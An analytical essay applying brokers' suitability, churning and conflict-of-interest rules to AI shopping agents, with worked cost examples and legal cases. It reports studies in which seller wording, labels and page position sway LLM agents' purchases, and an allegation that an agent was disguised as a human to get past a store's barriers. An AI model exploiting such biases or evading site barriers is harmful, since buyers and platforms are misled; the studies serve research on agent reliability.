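An agent can save time by inferring what a buyer needs, but it should do so only when the evidence is direct, a mistake would do little harm, and the buyer can see the assumption. For example, if she ordered cartridges for a particular printer last month, the agent can order the same type again, provided it states the assumption in the order confirmation.

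The kind of person a buyer seems to be is much weaker evidence of what they want. To explain the remaining third of the gap between men and women, Choukhmane and colleagues added a line such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts. GPT-5.2 recommended putting more in diversified stock funds when the prompt said the user was a man. Labels for race left its recommendations essentially unchanged. A buyer's sex is a poor guide to how much risk she wants to take, and an agent would learn more by asking her one question.

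When a model has no information about the buyer, it may fall back on its own tendencies. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) had three models take a standard investor questionnaire 100 times each without describing the investor. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored as more moderate. This is only suggestive, because the models are old and were playing an investor instead of advising one. Still, two buyers who make the same vague request could get different products because their providers use different models.

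Sensitive facts are the hardest case. A duty to know the buyer gives providers a reason to collect more data, which some would welcome. The brokers' rules partly address this because they require only facts that bear on the recommendation. An agent arranging travel insurance doesn't need the buyer's diagnosis, only whether the policy must cover an existing illness. It can ask her this as a yes-or-no question instead of searching her medical messages, so she can see what information it is seeking and refuse to give it.

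If she refuses, the agent should not look up the answer in her pharmacy receipts. FINRA's ban on assumptions about withheld facts supports this, although FINRA presumably meant guesswork, not accurate records. One could object that an agent that ignores a heart condition recorded in its own files will knowingly buy her the wrong policy. This objection has some force if she gave the agent that fact herself for a related purpose, since a broker must consider whatever a customer tells him in connection with a recommendation. In that case, the agent should ask whether she wants it to use the fact before doing so.

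### Declining to buy

An agent can still make a purchase when the buyer leaves a question unanswered, if one product would suit her whatever the answer. For example, if she won't discuss her health, the agent can buy an insurance policy that covers existing illnesses, as long as it explains why it chose the more expensive policy and she accepts the extra cost.

The agent should decline to choose a product when it lacks a fact that could change the choice, no single product would be acceptable under every possibility, and a mistake could cause serious or irreversible harm. For example, it should not choose a herbal supplement for someone who won't say what medicines she takes. It could still explain which drugs interact with the supplement and suggest that she ask a pharmacist.

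Once a buyer has answered the question and still wants the product, the agent no longer lacks information. SEC staff faced a similar problem with robo-advisers, many of which let clients choose a portfolio other than the one recommended. The staff suggested that the robo-adviser explain why another portfolio might suit the client's stated goals better, but didn't suggest that it block the client's choice. An agent should likewise give its reasons once and then follow a clear instruction, at least where the main risk is to the buyer's own money.

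A broker may not recommend an investment unless he has a reasonable basis to believe the customer can afford it, including any continuing payments. An agent that picks a $60-a-month subscription for a buyer with $40 left in her account each month has chosen badly, even if she said she wanted the best one. But if she names that subscription herself, the agent has made no recommendation, and whether to buy it is her decision. If she has let the agent see her account, it should tell her about the shortfall and ask whether to go ahead.

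## What the agent must know about products and alternatives

An agent that knows its buyer well can still choose badly if it knows too little about the products. Under the care obligation in Regulation Best Interest, a broker must understand what he recommends and should generally compare it with reasonable alternatives. He doesn't have to find the single best product or the cheapest.

But cost does settle one kind of case. The SEC considers it a breach to recommend the more expensive of two identical securities.

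In their bulletin on care obligations, which has no legal force, SEC staff said they expect brokers to start comparing alternatives before settling on a product. A broker who picks a mutual fund and then compares only its share classes (versions of the same fund with different fees) has started too late. An agent makes the same mistake if it settles on one television and then compares only the stores that sell it.

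### From a listing to a choice

To meet this obligation, an agent must verify the claims that matter, work out the total cost, exclude any product that doesn't meet a need, compare the rest, and give a reason for its choice.

An agent shouldn't rely on a sales page for the facts about a product, just as brokers can't rely blindly on a company for the facts about its own shares. It should read the policy wording for travel insurance, for example, and look for recalls of a child's car seat. It can check only the claims that could change the choice, but it should treat any of these it can't confirm as unknown.

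The total cost often differs from the price. SEC staff expect brokers to count what a customer will pay to buy, hold and exit an investment over the time she is likely to own it. Suppose one printer costs $80 and uses 17.5 cents of ink a page, while another costs $200 and uses 1 cent. For someone who prints 100 pages a month for three years, the first printer costs $710 and the second $236. The $80 printer costs less overall only for someone who will print fewer than about 730 pages, so the agent can't work out the total cost without asking how much she prints.

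The agent should rule out products that don't meet the buyer's essential needs before it compares prices. Otherwise, a saving can make up for a missing essential. An agent that scored policies on price and cover together might rank Policy A above Policy C because it is $35 cheaper, even though Policy A excludes the buyer's heart condition. If no product meets every essential need, the agent should buy nothing. SEC staff warn that the "most appropriate" item on a short menu may still be wrong for the customer.

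The staff's view is that a broker who recommends a product for a special feature should consider whether the alternatives offer something similar. An AI agent that chooses Policy B for its 24-hour helpline should therefore check whether a cheaper policy also has one.

When the agent explains its choice, it should name the closest alternative and the difference that decided the matter. The buyer can check a reason like "Policy C gives the same cover as Policy B for $15 less", but not one as vague as "Best value for your needs".

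An agent that leaves the final decision to the buyer must also consider which products it shows side by side. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which shoppers give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. A shopper who would choose a high-quality product over a poor one may choose a middling one instead if an assistant shows her the high-quality and middling products as her two best options. The assistant has ranked them correctly, but the price gap now looks large beside the small gap in quality, so she gives up quality that is worth more to her than the money she saves. This result depends on the model's assumption about attention, and shoppers as a group can still gain. An agent could reduce the risk by describing the loss in quality as concretely as the saving, for example "$60 cheaper,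 two hours less battery life".

### How far to search

An agent should keep looking as long as the expected gain from one more option outweighs the effort of examining it. Marketing researchers have used this trade-off since 1990 to model which brands shoppers consider, as Guo and colleagues note.

Suppose the prices of policies with adequate cover are spread evenly between a lowest price *L* and a highest price *H*, and the best price found so far is *p*. The next quote will beat *p* with probability (*p* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*), and when it does, it will save (*p* − *L*)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more quote is therefore

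(*p* − *L*)² / 2(*H* − *L*).

If each quote costs *c* to obtain, the searcher should stop on reaching a price of

*p*\* = *L* + √(2*c*(*H* − *L*)).

Suppose prices range from $125 to $165. If a person's time is worth $20 an hour and each quote takes 15 minutes to get, they spend $5 worth of time per quote, while an agent might spend 5 cents.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each quote | $5 | $0.05 |
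| Stops at a price of | $145 or less | $127 or less |
| Quotes needed, on average | 2 | 20 |
| Average price paid | $135 | $126 |
| Average price plus cost of searching | $145 | $127 |

A person who found Policy B at $140 would be right to buy it, because another quote would cost $5 and save $2.81 on average. An agent would do better to keep searching, because another quote would save it the same amount on average and cost only 5 cents. Policy C, at $125, is cheap enough that both the person and the agent could stop searching.

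These prices are invented, and an agent with only 12 insurers to compare would check them all. But the example shows why an agent should be expected to compare more products when each comparison takes little effort. The SEC limited brokers' duty to compare products largely because of what one person can manage. Morgan Stanley had told the SEC that it offered retail clients about 300 mutual funds that invest in large companies, and the SEC agreed that a broker need not be familiar with everything on such a platform. The SEC may, however, expect a broker with only a few products to understand all of them. The test is whether the review was reasonable under the circumstances, and an agent's circumstances differ from a person's because it can read 300 fund documents.

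Besides using computing power, a wider search can disclose more of the buyer's private information. An insurer may ask about her health before it gives a quote, so getting 20 quotes could mean telling 20 companies about her heart condition. She might prefer to pay a little more for a policy and tell fewer companies.

A wide search also exposes the agent to more false claims. If one listing in 50 wrongly promises to cover existing illnesses, the chance of finding at least one such listing is 4% among two policies and 33% among 20. The false listing may well rank first, because a policy that doesn't really provide the cover can be sold for less. An agent that searches widely should therefore check its finalists more carefully than a person who looks at two policies. It can rule out most policies on price and stated cover, then read the full wording of the best three or four.

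### Short menus and blocked stores

A provider can shorten the search by restricting where the agent looks. Brokers may also narrow the range of products they consider if they have a reasonable method for doing so, but that doesn't excuse ignoring a better product available to them. In 2021, the SEC settled a case against Rothschild Investment Corp., an adviser that had recommended money market funds that shared revenue with it. The SEC found that the adviser had breached its duty of care by failing to consider similar available funds that cost less and yielded more.

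Shopping agents can reach a growing range of products. According to Guo and colleagues, Amazon's Shop Direct now lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and Amazon's agent can buy tens of millions of them. A store with such access would struggle to argue that its agent could consider only the store's own stock.

Stores sometimes block shopping agents. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can log into a user's Amazon account, view products and start a purchase. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and its California equivalent, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human shopper to get past Amazon's barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress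 a rival that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because the company had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The order never took effect, because Perplexity obtained stays while it appealed.

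On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction and sent the case back. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the court reasoned that the Act concerns access by a person and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". It therefore concluded that the user, not the agent, had accessed Amazon's servers, partly because the information on the screen passed through her own device. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

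The decision helps buyers, but it is narrow. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers. The court also didn't order Amazon to admit agents, as Senator Warner's bill would require large platforms to do. And calling the agent a tool under a hacking statute doesn't settle what its provider owes the buyer. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, quotes the court as noting that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

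Agents will therefore continue to miss some stores, and they should tell the buyer which ones, and why, before she approves a purchase. A buyer would want to know whether a store blocks all agents or the provider left it out because it pays no commission, since only the second reason involves a conflict of interest.

The agent should mention websites it didn't search only when they could matter, because a full list would be useless. Suppose it has found a laptop for $800, and there is a 30% chance that a store it can't access sells the same one for $50 less. The expected saving is $15, and a five-minute check would take about $1.70 worth of the buyer's time, so the agent should suggest that she check. For a cheap product such as detergent, a standing note in the settings about unsearched stores would be enough.

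### Where a product sits on the page

Finding good alternatives doesn't help if the agent then chooses between them for bad reasons. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to measure what influences an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, taken from Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They asked the agent to buy a good product for a typical person. They shuffled the products' positions at random, varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", the store's own recommendation.

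They then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each feature a coefficient for how strongly it attracts or repels the agent. Comparing a feature's coefficient with the one for price shows how large a price change would offset the feature. If a label has the coefficient *b* and the logarithm of price has the coefficient −*a*, a seller that gains the label can multiply its price by *e*^(*b*/*a*) and remain as attractive to the agent as before. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the "Overall Pick" label, this multiplier is *e*^(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, so the label offsets a price increase of 92%.

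| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Gets twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The percentages are the price increases that each change would offset. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chance of selection, from 10% to between 8% and 9%.

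Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made little difference. The bias also persisted when they received the products as a plain text list instead of a web page, so commerce protocols that give agents structured data won't remove it. When prices differed only slightly, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time, a failure that would put a securities broker in breach of duty.

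Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite had no clear effect in three-quarters of the tests but produced large gains in the rest. The largest gain was 23.6 percentage points of market share, for a phone cover.

AI developers have since replaced all three models. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reported the same general pattern, with position effects that vary by model. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found, in separate experiments in a realistic web store, that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted agents' decisions.

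### What one sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of sellers' wording more directly. They paired products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the two listings. They then asked a model which product it would recommend, and raised the price of the product with the added sentence in steps, up to 26% above the other. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model still picks that product when it costs a fraction *g* more, then

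price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

For example, if the model picks the product 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 40% of the time at 18%, the price-equivalent is about 15%. Each test used six pairs of products at eight prices, with 24 trials for each combination, or 1,152 trials. The sentence appeared equally often on each product and in each position, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The study included 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products.

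The simpler method is to count how often a model picks the labelled product when both products cost the same. Six of the conditions tested on GPT-4o with headphones look almost equally powerful by that method, because the model chose the labelled product at least 95% of the time in each. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

| Sentence added to the listing (GPT-4o) | Headphones | Coffee machines |
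|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| A recommendation by experts in the product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | Over 26% |

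The best-seller sentence offset a 12.9% price increase, or about $17 on $130 headphones. A seller could add that sentence, charge $17 more than a rival for an equivalent product, and still win half the sales that GPT-4o decided. Counting how often the agent chooses each product can misrank the sentences' influence. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the "few left" product 95% of the time and the "9 out of 10" product 72% of the time, but the "9 out of 10" sentence offset a price increase about 14 times as large.

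The effect of these sentences varied considerably between models. With the 10,000-customer sentence, Llama 3.3 70B accepted a price 13.4% higher, compared with only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. Most of the sentences had no effect on Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text, but it accepted a price 15.4% higher for the "#1" claim. A high figure can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the labelled headphones at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%.

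The percentages are approximate. Rewording the request to the model shifted the larger ones by up to 8 points, and results for the 10,000-customer sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. The agent also chose between only two products and couldn't look anything up, so a real agent that checked reviews might be less easily swayed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest models may respond differently.

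### When a best-seller label carries information

A label can change the agent's choice without distorting it. If the listings for two pairs of headphones are otherwise the same, it is sensible to prefer the pair that more people buy, because a product with a serious fault tends to lose customers. Buecheler and colleagues accept this, and say that for claims about sales or experts, the price-equivalent measures the combined effect of the information and its presentation.

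Some of their results can't be explained this way. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so the extra 22.3% that GPT-4o would pay for the first wording is distortion. The position effects in the mock store are also hard to defend, because products were placed at random, whereas in a real store a high position may reflect good sales (or payment by the seller). GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two, so they can't all have been responding to the same sign of quality.

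The best-seller sentence is harder to judge, and a researcher would first have to find out what such labels predict. Suppose that buyers return 10% of ordinary headphones and 6% of best-sellers, and that each return costs the buyer $60 in money and trouble. The label is then worth 4% of $60, or $2.40. To be worth $17, it would have to lower the chance of a return by 28 percentage points, which is impossible if buyers return only 10% of ordinary headphones. Best-sellers might have other advantages, such as cheaper spare parts, which a researcher could also measure.

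Researchers could also give the agent the facts that the label is supposed to indicate. If the agent prefers a best-seller because it is probably more reliable, the preference should shrink when both listings show the same verified return rate. If the agent still pays 13% more, reliability can't be the reason. Researchers could also test whether the agent responds much more to a sales figure confirmed by the store than to a seller's unsupported claim, as it should if it treats the label as evidence.

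An agent doesn't have to wait for these studies, because it can try to verify "best-selling" like any other claim. Its provider could give every listing the same fields in the same order and leave out sales claims that the agent can't confirm. The provider could also have the agent repeat the comparison several times with the products in a different order. If the winner keeps changing, the agent has no firm preference between the leading products and should buy the one with the lowest total cost.

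## Judging a series of purchases, not only each one

An agent can make purchases that are each sensible but add up to too much. In securities trading, the quantitative suitability test forbids excessive trading even when each trade is suitable on its own, and Regulation Best Interest applies a version of this test to any series of transactions that a broker recommends. An agent with standing authority to restock a kitchen, take out subscriptions or replace old devices could cause the same problem, since the person it buys for may never look at the purchases as a whole.

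### Two cases of too much trading

Samuel Mihara, an engineer, invested $30,000 through the brokerage Dean Witter in January 1971. He had to approve trades, but he relied heavily on his broker, George Gracis, who recommended shares in makers of double-knit fabric. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co* (1980), Mihara held half of his 1971 securities for 15 days or less. He made many of the purchases with borrowed money, so he often had to add funds as the shares fell. By May 1973 he had lost $46,464, while Gracis had earned $12,672 in commissions, most of it early on.

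Mihara sued for churning, the fraud of trading excessively to generate commissions. A jury found for him, and the appeals court affirmed. To prove churning, a customer must show that the trading was excessive for her objectives, that the broker controlled it, and that he intended to defraud her or recklessly disregarded her interests. The court held that the churning was itself the scheme to defraud, rejecting the defendants' argument that Mihara had to prove fraudulent intent for every trade. It also found that a broker has enough control if the client routinely follows his advice.

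Mihara had received a confirmation slip for each trade. The court relied on an earlier case in which a customer could learn from such slips what she had bought, but not that the trading was excessive. Similarly, a buyer with 200 order confirmations can see what her AI agent bought, but may not be able to tell from them that it bought too much.

Kenneth Krull's customers did better than Mihara, but Krull still lost his case. Between 1990 and 1993 he moved eight customers in and out of mutual funds more than 100 times, and nearly all the funds charged a fee on purchase. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Krull v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001), every customer made money and signed a form consenting to each switch. But six of them together earned $81,705 less than if they had kept their first funds, and Krull collected more than $171,000 in commissions.

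His explanations were unconvincing. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Kenneth C. Krull* (1998) describes how he moved seven customers out of one fund between June and November 1992, five of them back in by April 1993, and all five out again that June. He admitted that leaving the fund had been a mistake. The brokers' association examined 147 of his switches one by one, cleared 30 and found 115 wholly unjustified. The Ninth Circuit upheld a one-year suspension, a $20,000 fine and an order to repay the $81,705.

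The court treated Krull's case as one of suitability, which concerns the quality of an investment, rather than churning, which concerns the quantity of trades. But the outcome still depended on the pattern of trades, because the SEC presumes that repeated switching between funds with purchase fees is unsuitable unless the seller shows unusual circumstances that justify it.

In June 2020, FINRA stopped requiring proof that the broker controlled the account. It had argued in *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) that the requirement in effect made customers admit they couldn't evaluate the advice. A similar rule for agents would stop a provider from defending excessive purchases of detergent on the ground that the buyer approved each one. The rule would still cover only purchases the agent chose or suggested, not those the buyer thought of herself.

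### The two ratios

Regulators use two ratios to detect excessive trading:

turnover rate = purchases in a year / average account value

cost-to-equity ratio = trading costs in a year / average account value

Account value here excludes borrowed money. Suppose a customer with an average of $20,000 in her account buys $160,000 of securities in a year and pays $5,000 in commissions and other costs. Her turnover rate is 8 and her cost-to-equity ratio is 25%, so her investments must gain 25% before she makes any money.

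Both figures are above the usual warning levels, which FINRA's notice collects from past cases.

| Customer | Turnover rate | Cost-to-equity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General warning level | 6 | Above 20% |
| Cautious investors, levels that have supported a finding of excess | As low as 2.1 | As low as 8.7% |
| Speculators who could afford the losses, level one panel accepted | 9.6 | – |

Mihara's account had a turnover rate of 9.3 in 1971. No turnover rate is conclusive, and a pattern of selling investments soon after buying them can be enough to show excessive trading without one.

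The cost-to-equity ratio equals the turnover rate multiplied by the cost of each dollar of purchases. In the example, that cost is 3.125 cents, so a turnover rate of 8 gives a ratio of 25%. If trading cost 0.1 cents per dollar, the same turnover would use up 0.8% of the account. Brown (1996), in *Churning*, used data from 23 cases to argue that a ratio of commissions to equity should replace turnover, because commissions are the actual harm. That seems right, at least where trading is cheap.

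But both ratios can be low even when infrequent trades are expensive. Krull's customers held each fund for about 11 months, which implies a turnover rate of about 1.1. If the purchase fee were 5%, the cost-to-equity ratio would be about 5.5%. Krull asked the SEC to judge him by these ratios, but it refused because the high purchase fees made the funds unsuitable for frequent trading.

### Measuring excess in a household

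A household's shopping has no account value to divide by. Income is a poor substitute, because a family with little money spends most of it on necessities however good its agent is. Four other measures are worth considering:

- **Spending against past use.** If a household uses one bottle of detergent a month and the agent orders one every three weeks, it buys about 17 bottles a year, or 1.4 times what the household needs.
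- **Overlapping subscriptions.** This is the difference between what the buyer pays and the cheapest set of subscriptions that covers everything she uses.
- **Return rate.** This is the share of the agent's purchases that the buyer sends back.
- **Unused goods.** This is the share of spending that goes on things nobody uses.

The table tries them on five invented cases. The first three involve an agent that buys too much, and the last two don't.

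| Case | Past use | Overlap | Returns | Unused goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent every three weeks, as above | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| An $11 music service on top of a $20 bundle that includes it | May miss it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if she uses only one |
| A working $800 phone replaced every 11 months instead of every three years | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the old phones sit in a drawer |
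| A new baby raises grocery spending by 40% | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The buyer orders shoes in two sizes and returns one pair | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

Returns may reveal an agent that chooses badly, but they are the weakest sign of one that buys too often, since few people send back a $12 bottle of detergent. Unused goods are the closest measure of the actual harm, but an agent can't tell what is sitting unused in a cupboard without asking the buyer or installing a camera. Unused subscriptions are easier to detect, because the service usually has a record of when the buyer last logged in.

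Past use and overlap are the most practical pair of measures for judging a series of purchases. The baseline for past use should come from the period before the agent took over, or from a check of what is left in the cupboard. Otherwise the agent's own excess orders will be counted as the household's normal consumption.

The warning levels should also depend on the buyer, as they do for investors. Someone who loves gadgets may want a new phone every year, and someone on a tight budget may object to a small surplus. For the phone in the table, the remedy in Krull's case suggests comparing what the buyer spent with what she would have spent by keeping what she had. Before any trade-in, replacing the phone every 11 months costs about $873 a year, compared with $267 a year for replacing it every three years. If the provider earns a commission on each phone, it should have to justify the extra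 $606.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Dean Witter's computer was supposed to flag accounts with 15 or more trades in a month. It flagged Mihara's account in April and May 1971 but missed it in March, when there were 33 transactions. The office manager discussed the account with Gracis and told Mihara he was "on top" of it, but the losses continued. A better system for a purchasing agent would suspend the agent's standing authority over a flagged product until the buyer had answered a question about it.

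### Whether agents buy more than people do

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Buecheler and colleagues cite, is the largest comparison so far. It contains 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions by 3,526 people, and only 14% of the sessions included a purchase. The researchers gave language models the history of a session and asked them to predict the shopper's next action. Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 predicted purchases disproportionately often, and tended to predict that the shopper would carry on or buy when the real person had closed the browser.

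Lu and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training and testing models on whether they complete a task, which in a shopping test means making a purchase. A small model they trained on real shoppers' clicks was better at predicting when people would leave, so the tendency doesn't seem to be inherent in language models.

This is weak evidence about buying agents. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, were given simplified page code without pictures, and were imitating shoppers rather than serving them. Many of the real shoppers may have been browsing with no plan to buy, whereas people usually send an agent to buy something.

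Two smaller studies used simulated shoppers. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), the shoppers put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. In *UXAgent* (2025), 60 shoppers were told to buy a jacket but could leave if they found nothing suitable. Of these, 45 bought one and 15 left, which shows that models can decline to buy. Neither result shows that models buy too much, because both sets of shoppers started with a shopping task.

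None of these experiments involved restocking or subscriptions, where even a slight tendency to buy would add up. If an agent checked 30 household products every week and wrongly reordered in 2% of checks, it would make about 31 unnecessary purchases a year, costing about $374 at $12 each. A researcher could test for this by having an agent check a simulated household with full cupboards every week for a simulated year and counting its orders, with and without a commission for the provider.

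### After the purchase

An agent with standing authority also has to decide what to leave alone. Brokers have no duty to monitor a customer's investments unless they agree to. If a broker promises a quarterly review, the SEC treats each review as producing a recommendation, and if he says nothing, the recommendation is to hold. He must also disclose how often he will review the account and what the review covers. A broker who reviews an account without having agreed to takes on no such duty.

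Under FINRA's older guidance, a "course of conduct" could create a duty to monitor, although silence isn't treated as advice. A commentary on JD Supra argues that investment advisers, whose fiduciary duty includes monitoring, may also be liable for implicit advice to hold. SEC staff say that anyone with a duty to monitor may need to keep considering alternatives after the purchase.

The best model for an agent with standing authority to buy is a broker who has agreed to monitor a customer's account. Under the rule for ordinary brokers, an agent could renew an unused subscription forever because it was a good choice at the start. An adviser's duty covers the whole relationship, so it could give a provider a reason to watch everything the household does. It makes more sense to treat standing authority as an agreement to monitor whatever that authority covers. An agent that manages subscriptions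 would then have to review them, while one that bought a single television would not have to review that purchase later.

The buyer should know how often reviews happen, because their frequency limits how much she can lose. An unused $15-a-month subscription costs her up to $45 between quarterly reviews and up to $180 between annual ones. SEC staff tell brokers who are recommending a type of account to consider whether the customer wants monitoring, and an agent could ask the buyer during setup whether she wants it.

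Monitoring can also cause the problem that Krull's customers had, because an agent that is always looking for a better deal will often find one. Suppose it finds a phone plan that costs $5 a month less but has a $40 activation fee. Over 12 months, the switch saves the buyer $20 after the fee. If the agent switches her again after four months, the first switch will have lowered her bills by $20 but cost her $40 in fees. Before each switch, the agent should estimate how long she will keep the new plan, taking into account how often it has switched her before.

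## Commissions, advertising and other conflicts of interest

An agent that keeps switching a buyer's phone plan may be badly designed, or its provider may earn a fee for every switch. By late 2026, several large AI companies were earning money that depended on what shoppers saw or bought. Such payments create conflicts of interest, and the law can require a company to disclose a conflict, mitigate it (reduce its effect) or eliminate it.

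### How providers earn money from shopping

OpenAI began showing ads in February to US adults on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans, and has since expanded to other countries, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It chooses ads by matching them with the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads. It labels them, displays them apart from the answer and keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health. It also promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year by the end of August, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers.

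OpenAI has also charged merchants for sales. Its Instant Checkout, announced in September 2025, let people buy without leaving the chat. The fee was 4%, or $32 on an $800 laptop, according to Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales*. OpenAI said that the fee didn't affect which products appeared. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered "whether Instant Checkout is enabled", along with price, quality and availability, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reports. So a merchant could rank higher for using the service that earned OpenAI its fee. OpenAI said this improves the user's experience, and a quick checkout is convenient. But a provider can have a good reason for its choice and still have a conflict of interest, because nobody outside can tell how much each reason counted. OpenAI gave Instant Checkout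 a lower priority in March 2026, according to the software vendor Core dna's *ChatGPT Ads and eCommerce*.

Amazon has more of these incentives at once. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes Alexa for Shopping, an assistant that compares products, fills carts and automates routine purchases. Advertisers' existing campaigns automatically qualify to appear in its conversations. One kind of ad, which opens a chat about a product, acts as "a virtual product expert". Amazon tells advertisers that Alexa can complete the sale, which shortens the path from seeing an ad to buying. Amazon says advertising helps shoppers find products that serve their needs, which is sometimes true. But it earns money from ads, from fees on outside merchants' sales and from selling its own competing goods, so it has several reasons to have Alexa favor one product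 over another.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects companies' official positions on advertising as of May 2026. Google's available statements concern search, where it lets existing search and shopping campaigns place ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads elsewhere on its platforms. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its product listings, and Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and unrequested product placements.

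A provider's agent can also use links that earn commissions for other companies. Many agents call outside tools, such as a product search, through a shared format called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues) examined 101,363 open servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. The ads were mostly affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator when someone buys. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of their links hid where they led. The figures are a lower bound, because servers that require a login may carry ads too.

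These ads are rare, but they expose a weakness in the usual disclosure rules, which depend on a person seeing the ad and its label together. When a tool returns an ad to an agent, the label goes only to the model, which may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard set of fields for each paid item, which the shopping app would show to the buyer regardless of what the model wrote.

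### Disclose, mitigate or eliminate

Regulation Best Interest uses all three responses and assigns them to different kinds of conflict.

| Conflict at a brokerage | What the firm's policies must do | Closest case for a buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any conflict connected with a recommendation | Disclose or eliminate it | Policy B pays the provider $35 |
| A reward that tempts an individual broker to put himself or the firm first | Mitigate it | An instruction to the agent to favour a sponsor |
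| A restricted range of products | Disclose the limits and stop them from leading to recommendations that put the firm first | The agent searches only insurers that pay |
| Sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards tied to selling specific securities, or types of security, within a limited time | Eliminate them | Extra weight for one brand of television during Black Friday week |

The ban in the last row is narrow. A brokerage may still reward staff for total sales or for gathering customers' assets, as long as it mitigates the resulting conflicts. The SEC singled out contests for particular securities because paperwork can't reliably counteract the pressure on a broker who needs two more sales of one fund by Friday.

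Copying these rules for buying agents would leave a gap. The duty to mitigate covers incentives for the people who work for a brokerage, but a buying agent is software and isn't paid. The $35 on Policy B goes to the provider, so under the conflict provisions alone the provider might only have to disclose it. The duty of care would still rule out Policy B, but that duty is harder to enforce when products are less alike. A rule for agents should therefore treat a sponsor's name in the agent's instructions, extra weight in a ranking, or a reward in training like a bonus paid to a salesman.

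Model Regulation 275, the rule for annuities, doesn't count commissions as a material conflict. Insurers pay for most annuity sales through commissions, so counting them would create a material conflict in nearly every sale. The regulation instead requires disclosure of commissions, and it separately requires insurers to eliminate the same kinds of short-term sales contests that the SEC bans.

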